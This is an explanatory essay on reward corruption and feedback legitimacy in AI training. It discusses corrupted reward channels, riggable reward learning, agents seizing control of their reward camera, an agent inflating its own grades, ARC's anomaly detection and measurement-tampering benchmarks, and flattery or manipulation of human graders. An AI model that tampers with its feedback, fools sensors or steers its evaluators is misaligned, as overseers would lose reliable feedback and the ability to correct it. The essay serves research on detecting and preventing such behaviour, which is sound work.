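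#### Why rewards alone are not enough

The theorem behind the mirror worlds has an exact form. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it can expect than an agent that knows which world it is in. Let M be the set of worlds with every possible reward function and corruption function, where rewards take evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. Then for any policy π, starting state s₀ and time t,

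Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ max Reg(M, π̌, s₀, t)

where Reg is the regret in the policy's worst world and the maximum is over all policies π̌.

A world with two rooms shows where the half comes from. An agent reads a reward of 0 in room A and 1 in room B. Either both readings are right, or both are reversed. If the agent spends a fraction p of its time in B, it loses 1 − p per step when the readings are right and p when they are reversed. The larger of these losses is always at least ½, which is half of 1, the most any policy can lose per step.

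Everitt and colleagues then assume that the designer can guarantee that some states are safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can easily move around and find high rewards. Even so, in some sets of worlds, an agent's average loss per step approaches 1 − 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states. With 100 states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. This happens even to an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward and does not aim to corrupt it. The agent learns about each state's reward only while in that state, so if a corrupt state shows a falsely high reward, no other state can provide evidence against it.

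#### How a second viewpoint helps

Decoupled feedback lets an agent learn about one state's reward while it is in another. Decoupled approval applies the same idea to actions. Suppose the agent knows that at most one of the two rooms corrupts its readings.

| | Read in room A | Read in room B | Possible true rewards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | A is 0 | B is 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
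| Decoupled feedback | A is 0, B is 1 | A is 0, B is 1 | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the agent can exclude only (1, 0), because that answer would require both rooms to be corrupt. With decoupled feedback, it can exclude every answer except (0, 1) for the same reason.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent's average loss falls to zero over time if it can learn each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case the majority is always right. If at most two states are corrupt, for example, at least three of any five will give the correct reward. A person's careful evaluation in the laboratory could meet the first condition, and stories that describe many situations could meet the second. Watching a person act often meets neither, because the person's choices mainly reveal the value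 of nearby states.

The agent still needs to be given a limit on how many states can be corrupt. Without one, it can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in the same way. The proof also assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. That is reasonable for a faulty sensor, but Everitt and colleagues think other assumptions probably suit human error better. If a report contains flattery, sending it to five graders exposes them all to it, and the majority may be wrong.

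When cross-checking isn't possible, "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" suggests that an agent choose at random among the states with high observed rewards, instead of always taking the highest. In a grid world with several good tiles and one corrupt tile, a standard learning algorithm averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01. Agents that chose at random earned true rewards between 0.67 and 0.77. Random choice helps only when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, and it doesn't make the signal more accurate.

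### Measuring a physical channel

A theorist writes down the corruption function, but in Kumar and colleagues' simulator REALab, where movable blocks store the reward, corruption follows from the simulated physics. Kumar and colleagues call feedback insecure if the agent may receive something other than what the feedback provider supplied, and inaccurate if what the provider supplied does not represent what the designer wants. They assume accuracy to study security.

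This gives them a simple measurement, which compares the number the provider writes with the number that comes back at the next reading. A difference shows that the channel failed, but they say they have no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions the channel needs. An agent may also bump into a block while exploring, or corrupt a reading that makes no difference to learning. They therefore recommend looking at corruption together with performance on the real task and comparing both with a baseline agent.

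Kumar and colleagues also say that tampering with the function that computes the feedback is no different from altering its output at every step, if the agent observes the same feedback either way. This fits a tracking account, in which the route doesn't matter. It also means that their measurement would show no problem if the agent wrote exactly the number the provider would have written.

Checking a channel can be expensive outside a simulator. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and subtly changes how the firm values its assets. The firm could detect this by selling everything from time to time, and might discover that assets it had valued at a million dollars sell for only ten dollars. But regular sales would cost so much that the firm might not notice the problem until it had lost a great deal.

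### Learning that the agent cannot steer

Lewis's conditions require a signal to vary with its subject. A feedback signal also should not vary with the agent's own wishes. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study this second requirement in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, for agents that are still learning what to value while they act.

Their example is a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever answer it gets. Being a banker is easier, so success is worth 10 for a banker and 1 for a doctor. The quality of this learning process depends on what the parents would say:

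- If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child has an even chance of "banker" whichever parent it asks. The process is unriggable, because the child can't shift the odds.
- If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing whom to ask. The process is riggable.

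Formally, let h be everything the agent has done and observed, μ a possible world and R a reward function. A process is uninfluenceable if there is some fixed rule P(R | μ) for which reward function is right in each world, such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The agent's experience then only helps it work out which world it is in. A learning process is unriggable if the reward function the agent learns, averaged over the possible outcomes, is the same for every policy.

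Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the example of the child with independent parents shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The mother's answer is a reliable guide only if "banker" is right in this world, and the father's only if "doctor" is, so no fixed rule can make both answers reliable.

An agent can exploit such a gap. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is normally rewarded when its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is ½ either way, so the process is unriggable. But the program will swap the rewards, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

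Riggable processes can be worse. Armstrong and colleagues put the child in a small grid world with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, and a penalty of 0.1 per move. In one version, the child knows that both parents would say "doctor". As long as it doesn't ask, it counts each career as equally likely to be right, so it avoids its parents and takes the money. This earns it 4.9 by its own calculation, but −0.1 by the reward function it would have learned if it had asked.

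#### Envelopes

Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by having it refer to what would have happened without the agent's interference. For example, an agent that maximises the reward function someone will write and put in an envelope an hour from now can write the function itself. It gains nothing by this if it instead maximises the function the person would have written had the agent never been switched on, because what the agent writes is not evidence of what the person would have written.

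In the grid world, the researchers used the same method by treating the mother's answer as correct, whether or not the child asks her. With independent parents, the ordinary child asks its father because he is closer. It expects to earn 5.2 but earns 2.45 when measured by the mother's answer. The child that always goes by its mother's answer earns 5.0. The researchers chose the mother as the standard, so this comparison is not evidence that she knows more about careers.

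A signal the agent cannot influence can still be worthless. If someone sealed a random number in an envelope before the agent existed, the agent could not influence it, but the number would track nothing. The best feedback would vary with the quality of the work and with nothing else the agent can change.

The drawback is that people must settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If Mara can revise her standards after talking to the agent, the agent can try to influence the revision, but if she can't, the agent is stuck with any mistake in her original standards.

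### The message and what it refers to

A designer can test whether a channel tracks the quality of reports by submitting reports of known quality. But Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an idealised agent that learns only from its rewards can never separate the message from what it refers to. If we send a large reward because something in the world pleases us, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased us, and no observation can refute this.

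Cohen and Hutter give a simple version in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so it has two hypotheses about which of them is its reward. It can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the hypothesis about the box, and from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

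The test is bound to favour the camera, because the agent receives its reward through the camera. Any experiment the agent runs on its rewards ends with a reading, and that reading always matches itself. In the mirror worlds, the agent ends up not knowing which states are good. Here it reaches a definite conclusion, which the designer would consider a mistake.

Cohen and Hutter say the argument assumes that the agent can interfere with its feedback, has no strong built-in beliefs about what the reward refers to, and is willing to experiment when the risk to its reward is small. It also assumes that the agent plans to maximise its reward, but Turner denies that training generally produces such agents. A designer could try to make any of these assumptions false. Decoupled feedback doesn't contradict the argument, because the agent in that setup starts out assuming that there is a true reward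 behind its readings and that only a few states distort them, rather than learning this from its rewards.

### An honest agent that grades itself

An agent could read each of its own reports carefully, work out the grade it merits by the designer's standards, and file that grade before Mara opens the report. If the report is worth 3, the agent files a 3. The agent passes Lewis's test as well as a prosthetic eye does, and if it is a better judge than Mara, it passes more easily than she would. But the designer appointed Mara to grade the reports, and she plays no part in producing these grades.

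This separates accuracy from authority, which usually go together. A filed score is accurate here if it matches the report's merit and would still have matched had the merit been different. It has authority if it comes from someone the designer has entitled to give it. In football, for example, the referee's decision stands even when it is wrong and a spectator's is right.

Authority alone isn't enough for legitimacy. If Mara reads a report properly and gives it a 7 when it deserves a 6, most people would let the agent learn from the 7, since human feedback always contains some error. But if she scored reports by the colour of their covers, the agent shouldn't learn from her scores, even though they would have full authority.

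It is harder to say whether accuracy alone is enough. The designer wants good reports, and the honest agent learns to write them from its scores just as it would from Mara's. One objection is that Mara's judgment partly determines what counts as a good report. If the task is to write prose that the designer's readers will enjoy, there may be no fact about merit apart from the considered opinions of people like her. Even so, an agent that predicted her considered opinions perfectly would still be accurate, so the objection doesn't settle the matter.

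A stronger reply is that training tends to destroy the honest agent's accuracy. Suppose it files a 9 for one in every hundred reports that merit a 6. Nobody corrects these entries, and they earn more than the honest ones. If each round of training again scales the frequency of a behaviour by its score, the odds of an inflated entry grow by a factor of 9/6 (1.5) per round. After twelve rounds, more than half of the reports worth 6 get a 9. Mara makes mistakes too, but training doesn't reward her for them. (It may reward the agent for causing them.)

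The honest agent passes the test when we examine it, but its scores track merit only as long as it stays honest, and it benefits from every lapse. The designer could remove this objection by reading a sample of the reports, correcting the scores, and then letting the agent grade itself under continued checks. The scores in the file might be the same as before, but someone with no stake in high scores would now notice if they stopped matching the reports.

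This suggests that legitimacy needs accuracy first, and needs authority mainly because accuracy seldom lasts unless someone is responsible for maintaining it. Bypassing Mara would then do no harm to the feedback if the agent's honesty were guaranteed. Some readers will object that the designer is entitled to decide who grades the work, even when another grader would do it equally well, so the honest agent still wrongs the designer. That wrong would be a reason to stop the agent from filing scores, but it is less clearly a reason not to learn from the scores already in the file.

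## The right way as the normal working of a mechanism

The honest agent's scores match its reports, but they do not get into the file the way scores normally do. Several philosophers see a similar fault in the climber. On their view, people have some mechanism that normally turns intentions into movements, and a causal chain is deviant when the movement happens without that mechanism working as it should.

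### Leaving the details to specialists

The idea comes from the theory of perception. In 1961 Paul Grice argued that a person sees an object only if the object causes their experience in the right kind of way, which he explained by giving examples. When someone looks at their hand in good light, the hand makes it look to them as though a hand is there. Seeing is having an experience that an object causes in that kind of way, whatever it turns out to be, and Grice left the details to specialists. Keil discusses this move under the name "Gricean deference". It need not be evasive, since people used the word "water" successfully for the stuff in rivers and wells long before chemists found out what it was made of.

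Alvin Goldman took the same view of action in 1970. He held that wants and beliefs cause intentional actions in a characteristic way, that describing it fully would take a great deal of neurophysiology, and that nobody could fairly demand this of a philosopher. In 1981 the philosopher David Armstrong added a comparison with computers. A computer may produce the right output through a disorder in its internal processes rather than by its standard procedure. A person's internal mechanisms can malfunction too, and Armstrong thought this happens to the climber.

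Keil replies that it's hard to see which mechanism has malfunctioned. The climber's practical reasoning works well, and the same laws of nature govern his hand as anyone else's. There is no natural line between normal and deviant chains, so somebody has to sort the cases into intentional and unintentional ones before a physiologist can look for what the unintentional ones have in common. They may have nothing in common, since panic, a muscle spasm and a fit of giggles could all loosen a climber's grip by different routes. Samples of water, by contrast, share a chemical structure, which is why pointing at a few was enough to pick out the kind.

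Alfred Mele tried to help the specialist by imagining people whose motor control system shuts down whenever something interferes with the normal guidance of their movements. For such people, a physiologist could tell the climber's loosening grip from an action. Mele left open whether humans are built this way, and Keil points out that the solution would not cover the gunman even if they are.

In Wayne Wu's more recent account, the mechanism is attention directed by an intention. As Shepherd (2021) explains in *The Shape of Agency*, Wu starts from the fact that a person usually faces many things they could act on and many ways of responding to each. An intention directs the person's attention, which links one target to one response. Wu requires this link to be "appropriate". Shepherd objects that if the link can go wrong, we still need to know when it is appropriate, and if every link that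 produces the intended behaviour counts as appropriate, the word excludes nothing.

In *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, Magill starts from what goes wrong for the climber, whose awareness of what he is thinking of doing unnerves him. Magill infers that the right kind of cause is a mechanism that responds to a person's attitudes and habits but whose operation they are not directly aware of, so it cannot unnerve them. Such a mechanism would also explain how someone who means only to exercise on the bottom stair can get lost in thought and climb halfway up, with every step under control. But a fault could also operate without the climber's awareness. For example, forming the intention to let go might set off a small seizure that opens his hand. To exclude the seizure, Magill has to rely on the requirement that the mechanism be "suitably responsive" to attitudes, where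 "suitably" serves much the same purpose as "in the right way".

### Function, competence and reliability

Other philosophers have tried to say what normal working is without naming the mechanism. In 2003 Berent Enç appealed to functions. Roughly, he required the intention to cause each step on the way to the movement because that step leads to the intended result. In a thermostat, for example, a metal strip bends when the room cools and closes a circuit, and the strip is there because closing the circuit turns on the heating. Similarly, the ordinary nerve signals from an intention to a hand occur because signals of that sort open hands. The climber's nervousness also opens his hand, but that isn't why it occurs, so his chain is deviant.

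It is hard to say what makes such a "because" true. The usual answer is that evolution or learning kept the mechanism because of what it did in the past. But suppose an exact copy of a calm climber came into existence by chance and let go of a rope. On this historical account, the copy's nerves would have no functions because they have no history, so the copy would not let go intentionally. Many people find this hard to accept. If function instead depends on what a mechanism does now, the account becomes closer to one based on reliability.

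Ernest Sosa's account relies on competence. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his book *Judgment and Agency* sets out three ways of assessing a judgement. It can be accurate, adroit (the person used a competence) and apt (its accuracy manifests that competence). Sosa extends this to action, so someone acts intentionally when their success manifests their competence. According to Shepherd, competence for Sosa includes basic skill, being in the right shape (awake and sober, for a driver) and being in the right situation (a working car and a passable road). The climber may be very skilled with ropes, but his nerves mean he is not in the right shape, and his loosening grip does not manifest his skill.

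Sosa treats manifestation as a basic notion that we recognise by intuition. Suppose a fragile glass is about to hit the floor when it is shattered by a ray that would also have shattered an iron dumbbell. The glass is fragile and it breaks, but its breaking does not manifest its fragility. Shepherd finds this view attractive but worries that such intuitions can mislead. In an example adapted from Sosa, an archer shoots at a target around a bend. A strange wind pushes the arrow off course, then its tail grazes a tree, which brings it back on course. Sosa says that the archer does not hit the target intentionally. Shepherd says that if the wind and the tree always work this way in that place, no luck is involved and the archer does hit it intentionally. People who call it luck are imagining a different place, where the wind might easily have blown another way.

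A further objection in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is that mechanisms can also perform accurately, adroitly and aptly, so Sosa has not said what structure agents have that mechanisms lack. This gap in a theory of agency would be an advantage in a theory of feedback, because a filing program has no intentions but can still do its job well or badly.

Shepherd's own account replaces manifestation with reliability. It starts from the agent's actual circumstances and considers a "comprehensive" set of similar ones, which includes every relevant fact about the agent and the ways things might have varied. An agent's behaviour in carrying out a plan is non-deviantly caused, relative to that set, if and only if

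1. the behaviour matches the plan to a degree that is normal for this agent across the set,
2. it comes about by causal pathways that lead to that degree of match often enough across the set, and
3. the plan is among its causes.

In the ordinary version of the climber's story, panic could just as easily have made him freeze, grip harder or let go at a different moment. The pathway through panic too rarely leads to what he planned, so the second condition fails.

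Success need not be common, because some things are difficult. A player whose long shots seldom go in can still score non-deviantly, as long as the same process produces the shots that score and the ones that miss. The agent also need not be able to carry out other plans, although John Bishop's sensitivity condition requires this. Shepherd considers a case from Erasmus Mayr in which one man can wiggle his ears in only one way, and a second man, who lacks the ability, intends to wiggle his and does so by a fluke. In both cases, the only relevant dependence is that the ears would have stayed still without the intention. Shepherd distinguishes the two men by the fact that only the first could do it again.

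The account has trouble when success is too easy. Shepherd imagines an angel who balances on the head of a pin and intends to fall. The angel's intentions produce random movements, but any movement will cause a fall. Shepherd accepts that the fall is non-deviantly caused, since the angel planned only to fall somehow. By the same reasoning, a climber with a very loose grip and an equally simple plan lets go non-deviantly when he panics. Shepherd replies that the climber's plan may have been more specific, but it need not have been, and for many readers this climber is as clear a case of deviance as Davidson's.

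A second difficulty is choosing the set. Shepherd describes someone who performs well while anxious but well rested. This success looks like a fluke among anxious performances but normal among well-rested ones. Including both facts is sensible, but somebody still has to judge which facts are relevant and what could have varied. Designers face the same choice when they decide which past scores to treat as examples of normal feedback.

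### The normal reason for a good reading

Grice's move has a counterpart in AI safety, although the comparison is an inference. In 2022 Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* that designers could start from trusted examples and ask whether each new good reading occurs for the same reason. ("ELK" stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to reveal what it has worked out but does not report.)

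Suppose that cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and an AI model predicts what they will show if people follow a given plan. The diamond may still appear on camera either because the plan protects it or because the plan fools the cameras. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains that if corrupting the sensors is easier than achieving the goal, a system that looks for plans with good predicted readings may be very good at corrupting the sensors.

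Under the proposal, the designer collects examples in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there, then finds an explanation of how the model's internal calculations predict that it will appear. For each new plan, the designer checks whether the same explanation applies. In the trusted examples, the picture is stable because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture is just as stable, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. ARC argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test, because the arrangement normally persists when small disturbances don't change it, whereas here a very large disturbance happened to restore it.

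An anomaly in ARC's sense is an input that the model handles in a strange way, even if the input looks familiar. A strange input that the model handles in its ordinary way does not count. The proposal also depends on explanations of a model's behaviour. In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation" in this sense and thought there was a good chance that nobody would be able to find such explanations in practice.

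Christiano did not assume that the trusted examples are perfectly clean. Suppose there are several separate reasons why a reading may be good, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and that the designer thinks bad reasons account for at most a small share ε. A set of reasons is then "plausibly good" if

sum of p over the set ≥ (1 − ε) × (sum of p over all the reasons).

The designer accepts a new reading only if every plausibly good set explains it. In the grading example, suppose that 60% of the trusted 9s are due to a strong argument, 39% to good evidence, 0.6% to wit and 0.4% to a bug, and that ε is 1%. Argument and evidence together explain 99%, so they form a plausibly good set without the bug, and the designer rejects a new 9 that is due to the bug. The designer accepts a 9 for good evidence, because any set without evidence explains at most 61%. But the designer also rejects a 9 for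 wit, because the percentages alone can't be used to tell a rare merit from a rare fault. If the bug had caused 5% of the trusted 9s, every plausibly good set would include it, and the designer would accept new 9s due to the bug. Raising ε to 10% would lead the designer to reject them again, along with more of the 9s given for unusual merits.

### Testing the idea on measurement tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four text datasets for testing such methods. Each example comes with several measurements of whether some good outcome occurred. The measurements are always right in the trusted examples, but in the untrusted ones they are sometimes all positive even though the outcome did not occur. A method has to tell these "fake positives", as Roger and colleagues call them, from real positives without being told whether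 the outcome occurred in any of the untrusted examples.

The simplest collection represents the vault with short computer programs. A list contains a diamond, and a "robber" and a "protector" run commands on it. Three measurements give the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and whether its description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has rewritten the other two measurements so that they always give the results expected of a diamond.

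Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, and most of their methods look for signs of tampering in a model's internal activity. One method learns what that activity looks like when the measurements contradict each other, as they do when tampering only partly succeeds, and looks for the same signs when all the measurements agree. "Dirtiness probing" learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look stranger than real ones. A third method erases the information about whether all the measurements are positive and then learns from the trusted examples. A fourth leaves some of the untrusted examples out of one part of the model's training.

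| Collection | A typical fake positive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Decoys and rewritten measurements hide a theft | All four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI deceives an auditor about its profits | The first three beat the baselines, and looking for contradictions did best |
| Text properties | Other edits imitate the ones a condition should trigger | Looking for contradictions and dirtiness probing beat the baselines |
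| Function correctness | A wrong program passes all its tests | The baselines did better than the new methods |

In the last collection, for example, a program that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead, and passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. No method came close to perfect on the stories, and some methods that learned only from trusted examples ranked fake positives above real ones. The methods did well on the diamond collection, which Roger and colleagues regard as their least realistic. The paper describes the best methods there as close to a classifier trained on the true answers in one place and far from it in another. Roger and colleagues wrote the discrepancies into the data themselves, so no AI had chosen to tamper with anything.

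In many of the diamond programs, as in the true overwrite, the diamond is still there but at least one measurement would have been positive even without it. Roger and colleagues left these cases out when they scored the methods, because a detector of missing diamonds and a detector of tampering would disagree about them, and either detector could remove the incentive to tamper. An engineer who only wants to remove that incentive may therefore not need to settle the dispute about the true overwrite.

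*Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the same work, points out that an AI that tampers successfully has information its overseer lacks, namely that the measurements are wrong. If overseers could reliably extract that information, they could train the AI not to tamper.

Later tests used "quirky" language models. In its *MAD research update*, the research group EleutherAI describes training models to answer accurately when a question began with the name Alice and to follow a fixed, unreliable rule of thumb when it began with Bob. A detector has to identify when a model has switched to Bob's way of answering. In 2025, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reported tests of many detectors, meant to find suspicious training signals so that people could investigate or discard them. Some detectors separated the two kinds of answer very well on some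 tasks, but none worked well on all of them. These experiments still lack the explanations that ARC hoped for and use a cruder notion of the normal reason, measuring how far a model's internal activity departs from what is usual.

### Two opposite errors

A detector that compares new scores with trusted ones may reject good feedback because it is new. For example, the first score sent over the engineer's replacement line reaches the file in a way no earlier score did. A report unlike any Mara has read may also earn its 9 for a reason not found in the trusted examples.

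ARC anticipated this problem. If nobody ever tries to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, then a clever new defence against a robber is as unusual as tampering with the camera, and the method may flag both. ARC suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody tries to steal the diamond or a clever defence stops the theft, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is safe. When a robber fools both sensors, they agree for some other reason. The designer can therefore look for where the causal histories of the two readings meet, and ignore how the diamond was kept safe. ARC put this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

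The remedy works well in the grading example. If Mara also writes each score in a notebook, the scores in the file and the notebook match because of her judgement. This holds whichever line carries the score and however original the report is. When a bug puts a 9 in the file, the notebook will usually show a different score.

The opposite error is to accept a fault because it has always been there. Suppose the filing program has added a point to the score of every report longer than ten pages since it was installed, and nobody has noticed. The extra point is then part of the normal reason for high scores in the trusted examples. If an engineer fixes the program, the detector may flag the first correct scores. Mara's notebook would expose this fault, but if Mara herself has always overrated long reports, both records will contain the mistake and comparing them won't reveal it.

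Shepherd's account is less vulnerable to these errors than a detector of unusual activity, because it depends on how often a route leads to what someone planned rather than how often the route occurs. If the plan is for scores to match merit, the new line passes at once and the extra point fails on long reports. But this test compares scores with merits, as the tracking accounts do, so the honest agent that grades itself also passes.

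### Who assigns the function

How often a thing does something does not determine whether that is its function. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, although that is their function, and a heart disease that everyone had would still be a disease. An appeal to function therefore has a good chance of avoiding both errors. The engineer installed the new line to carry Mara's scores, and it carries them. The program's function was to file her scores unchanged, and it has never done so for long reports, however normal the extra point has become.

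These verdicts depend on where functions come from, and a historical account of functions works poorly for anything shaped by training. Suppose a trained program replaces Mara, and training kept whatever made its scores agree with those of earlier human graders. If those graders overrated long reports, the program favours length because doing so produced agreement. On a historical account, favouring length is then one of its functions, so the familiar fault again counts as legitimate. The agent's habit of overwriting its scores is an even worse problem for this account. Training preserved the habit because it raised the number in the file, so the account implies that the habit is working as it should.

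We can't safely define normal working by what the builders of each part intended, either. The programmer whose software filled an empty field with a 9 after a crash may have added that default so that no field would ever be empty. The default would then have worked as intended, but the agent still shouldn't learn from the resulting score.

This leaves the designer of the whole channel. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts a heart, which didn't choose its job, with a reviewer, who has the job of writing a review only because they chose it. A feedback channel is between the two, because someone else chose its job. Here that job is to let Mara's judgement of a report's merit determine how training changes the agent.

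The definition then depends on the designer's intentions, as the plan-matching accounts did, but it requires less of the designer. Unlike a plan, a function describes what the route is for and leaves the route itself open. The designer can know that a repair serves the purpose and that the Super Mario bug defeats it without having foreseen the broken line or the bug. The slip also fails the definition, even though Mara's 9 is the right score, because a startled finger movement doesn't express a judgement. The true overwrite fails too, as do the honest agent's scores until the designer gives the agent the job of grading.

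Whether a channel is working normally can depend on whether we consider the function of the whole channel or the functions of its parts. Suppose one faulty program changes every score s to 10 − s, and a second faulty program does the same to the result. Each program fails at its own job, yet every score arrives intact, much as the archer's arrow reaches the target after the wind and the tree deflect it. A designer who discovered this would have no reason to discard the old scores, but would be wise to repair both programs at the same time.

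The idea of function is hardest to apply to Mara herself. The designer can say that her job is to judge merit, not just to give her opinion, and that flattery therefore interferes with it. But her judgement has no specification that an engineer could check it against, as a filing program does. To say when her judgement is working properly, the designer would need to know which ways of changing a grader's mind help her judge merit and which get in the way.

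## Feedback that passes through another person's mind

Flattery and persuasion both raise the filed score through Mara's own decision to enter a 9. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, credits John Bishop with the term "heteromesial" for causal chains of roughly this kind. A heteromesial chain runs from one person's intention to the behaviour that matches it through a second person's intentional action. Philosophers disagree about when the first person still counts as acting, and their reasons also bear on when a score is really the evaluator's.

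### A neurophysiologist and an assistant

In one of Peacocke's examples, a neurophysiologist reads a patient's intentions from the patient's brain, decides to fulfil them, and stimulates the patient's nerves so that the limbs move to match. If the patient had intended to raise the other arm, that arm would have gone up, so the movement meets the sensitivity condition. Yet most people would hesitate to say that the patient raised the arm.

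According to *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, Peacocke thought that people must originate their own actions, so he added a rule that the chain "should not run through the intentions of another person". This looks too strict in Bishop's case, where an assistant intentionally holds the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The rule excludes this chain, but a patient who then lifts a cup surely lifts it intentionally. The rule also looks arbitrary for a causal theorist, who accepts chains that run through nerves and wires and needs some reason to reject those that run through people.

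Bishop held that a second person matters only if they take over the first person's control. The neurophysiologist does, because it is up to him how the patient's body moves, even if his policy is always to match the patient's intentions. The assistant doesn't take over control, since they could drop the wires but couldn't choose a different movement.

Bishop made this precise by looking at where information about the movement goes. Someone lifting a cup senses where their arm is and adjusts it. Bishop kept the sensitivity condition and added that any feedback signal must return to the person's own central mental processes "if to anyone's". The assistant's patient can feel the arm and correct it, whereas in Peacocke's case only the neurophysiologist can correct the movement.

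*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* raises two main objections. First, the neurophysiologist could pass the information back to the patient, so that both had it. The condition would then no longer separate the neurophysiologist's case from the assistant's. Bishop could refuse to count information that arrives through another person, but he let the assistant carry signals outwards, so he would have to explain why nobody may carry them back. Second, mirrors and fake images could mislead a patient about where their arm is, even if the arm happened to move as they intended. The patient would then receive a signal that didn't come from that movement.

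Both objections have counterparts in grading, although the comparison is an inference. If Mara can look at the file after entering a score, she can notice if it was overwritten. Designers therefore have a good reason to show evaluators what the training process receives. But if the agent controls her screen, it can show her the 3 she entered while the training process uses a 9.

### When a second person's act breaks the chain

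Lawyers face a similar question when one person's act leads to harm through another's. They usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the first person's act, and then whether that act is closely enough connected to the harm. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, informed and deliberate act by a second person breaks the connection. In one of their examples, someone throws a lit cigarette into bracken, and the flames have almost died when someone else deliberately pours petrol on them. They conclude that only the second person caused the resulting forest fire.

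In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reasoned this way about a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for someone else. The other man injected himself and died. The court held that the supplier was not guilty of manslaughter, because the other man had freely chosen to inject himself.

The result changes if the second person is mistaken or under threat. A poisoner who tells a nurse that the poison is medicine is guilty of the killing, because the nurse gave it deliberately but did not know it was poison.

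If we extend this principle to Mara, the score is her doing when she enters it freely, on purpose and knowing what she is judging. If the agent has tricked her, the score is largely the agent's doing, even though she pressed the key. Legitimate feedback plausibly has to be her own doing, but that isn't enough, because a bribed Mara would meet this requirement.

The principle also relies on a judgement about how much freedom and knowledge a person needs, which depends partly on moral views. A court can settle this for the case before it, but a designer needs an answer that covers thousands of conversations between an agent and its graders.

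### Whose judgement it should be

In Peacocke's example, we want to know whether the patient acted, and the second person's control is a problem because it prevents the movement from being the patient's own action. Feedback needs its evaluator to have that kind of control. This is an inference, since the philosophers were writing about bodily movements. The agent comes first in the chain and Mara second, and we want the score to be up to her. If the agent could make her enter any number it liked, she would be like the assistant with the wires, and the agent would in effect be writing its own score.

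We can also put Mara in the patient's place. She intends to give the report the score it merits, and the agent interferes between that intention and the number she enters. Buckareff argues that interference of this kind can stop a decision from being a person's own. He discusses an example by the philosopher Derk Pereboom, in which Professor Plum is about to decide whether to kill Ms White. Neuroscientists press a button that makes him reason more selfishly, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. Pereboom holds that Plum acts intentionally but not freely. Buckareff holds that Plum doesn't even decide intentionally, because the route from his intention to make up his mind to his decision runs through the neuroscientists' intentions.

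Many readers will say that Plum still decides, because he weighs reasons and responds to them, however unfairly the neuroscientists have influenced him. Buckareff's argument also depends on a theory that adding an outside causal power to a process can change what kind of process it is. We need only a weaker claim for feedback. Praise that makes Mara more lenient just before she grades works much as the button does, and we can distrust her score without denying that she chose it.

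Not every outside influence takes over a decision. Buckareff allows that Plum could rely on an implanted device that replaced damaged parts of his brain, or on neuroscientists who had promised to help him achieve whatever he wanted. In Pereboom's case, however, the neuroscientists guarantee an outcome that they have chosen.

This distinction helps with the case of the persuaded grader. An agent that points out a merit is helping Mara do what she set out to do if it would have pointed out a fault as readily. If it would have kept quiet about a fault, it is steering her towards a high number, even if everything it tells her is true. It still can't guarantee the number, because Mara can check the merit for herself and decide it isn't worth three points.

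### Persuasion and manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that process by deceiving them. This distinction fits the persuaded grader but leaves out sincere flattery. The agent may praise Mara for reading carefully, and the praise may be true.

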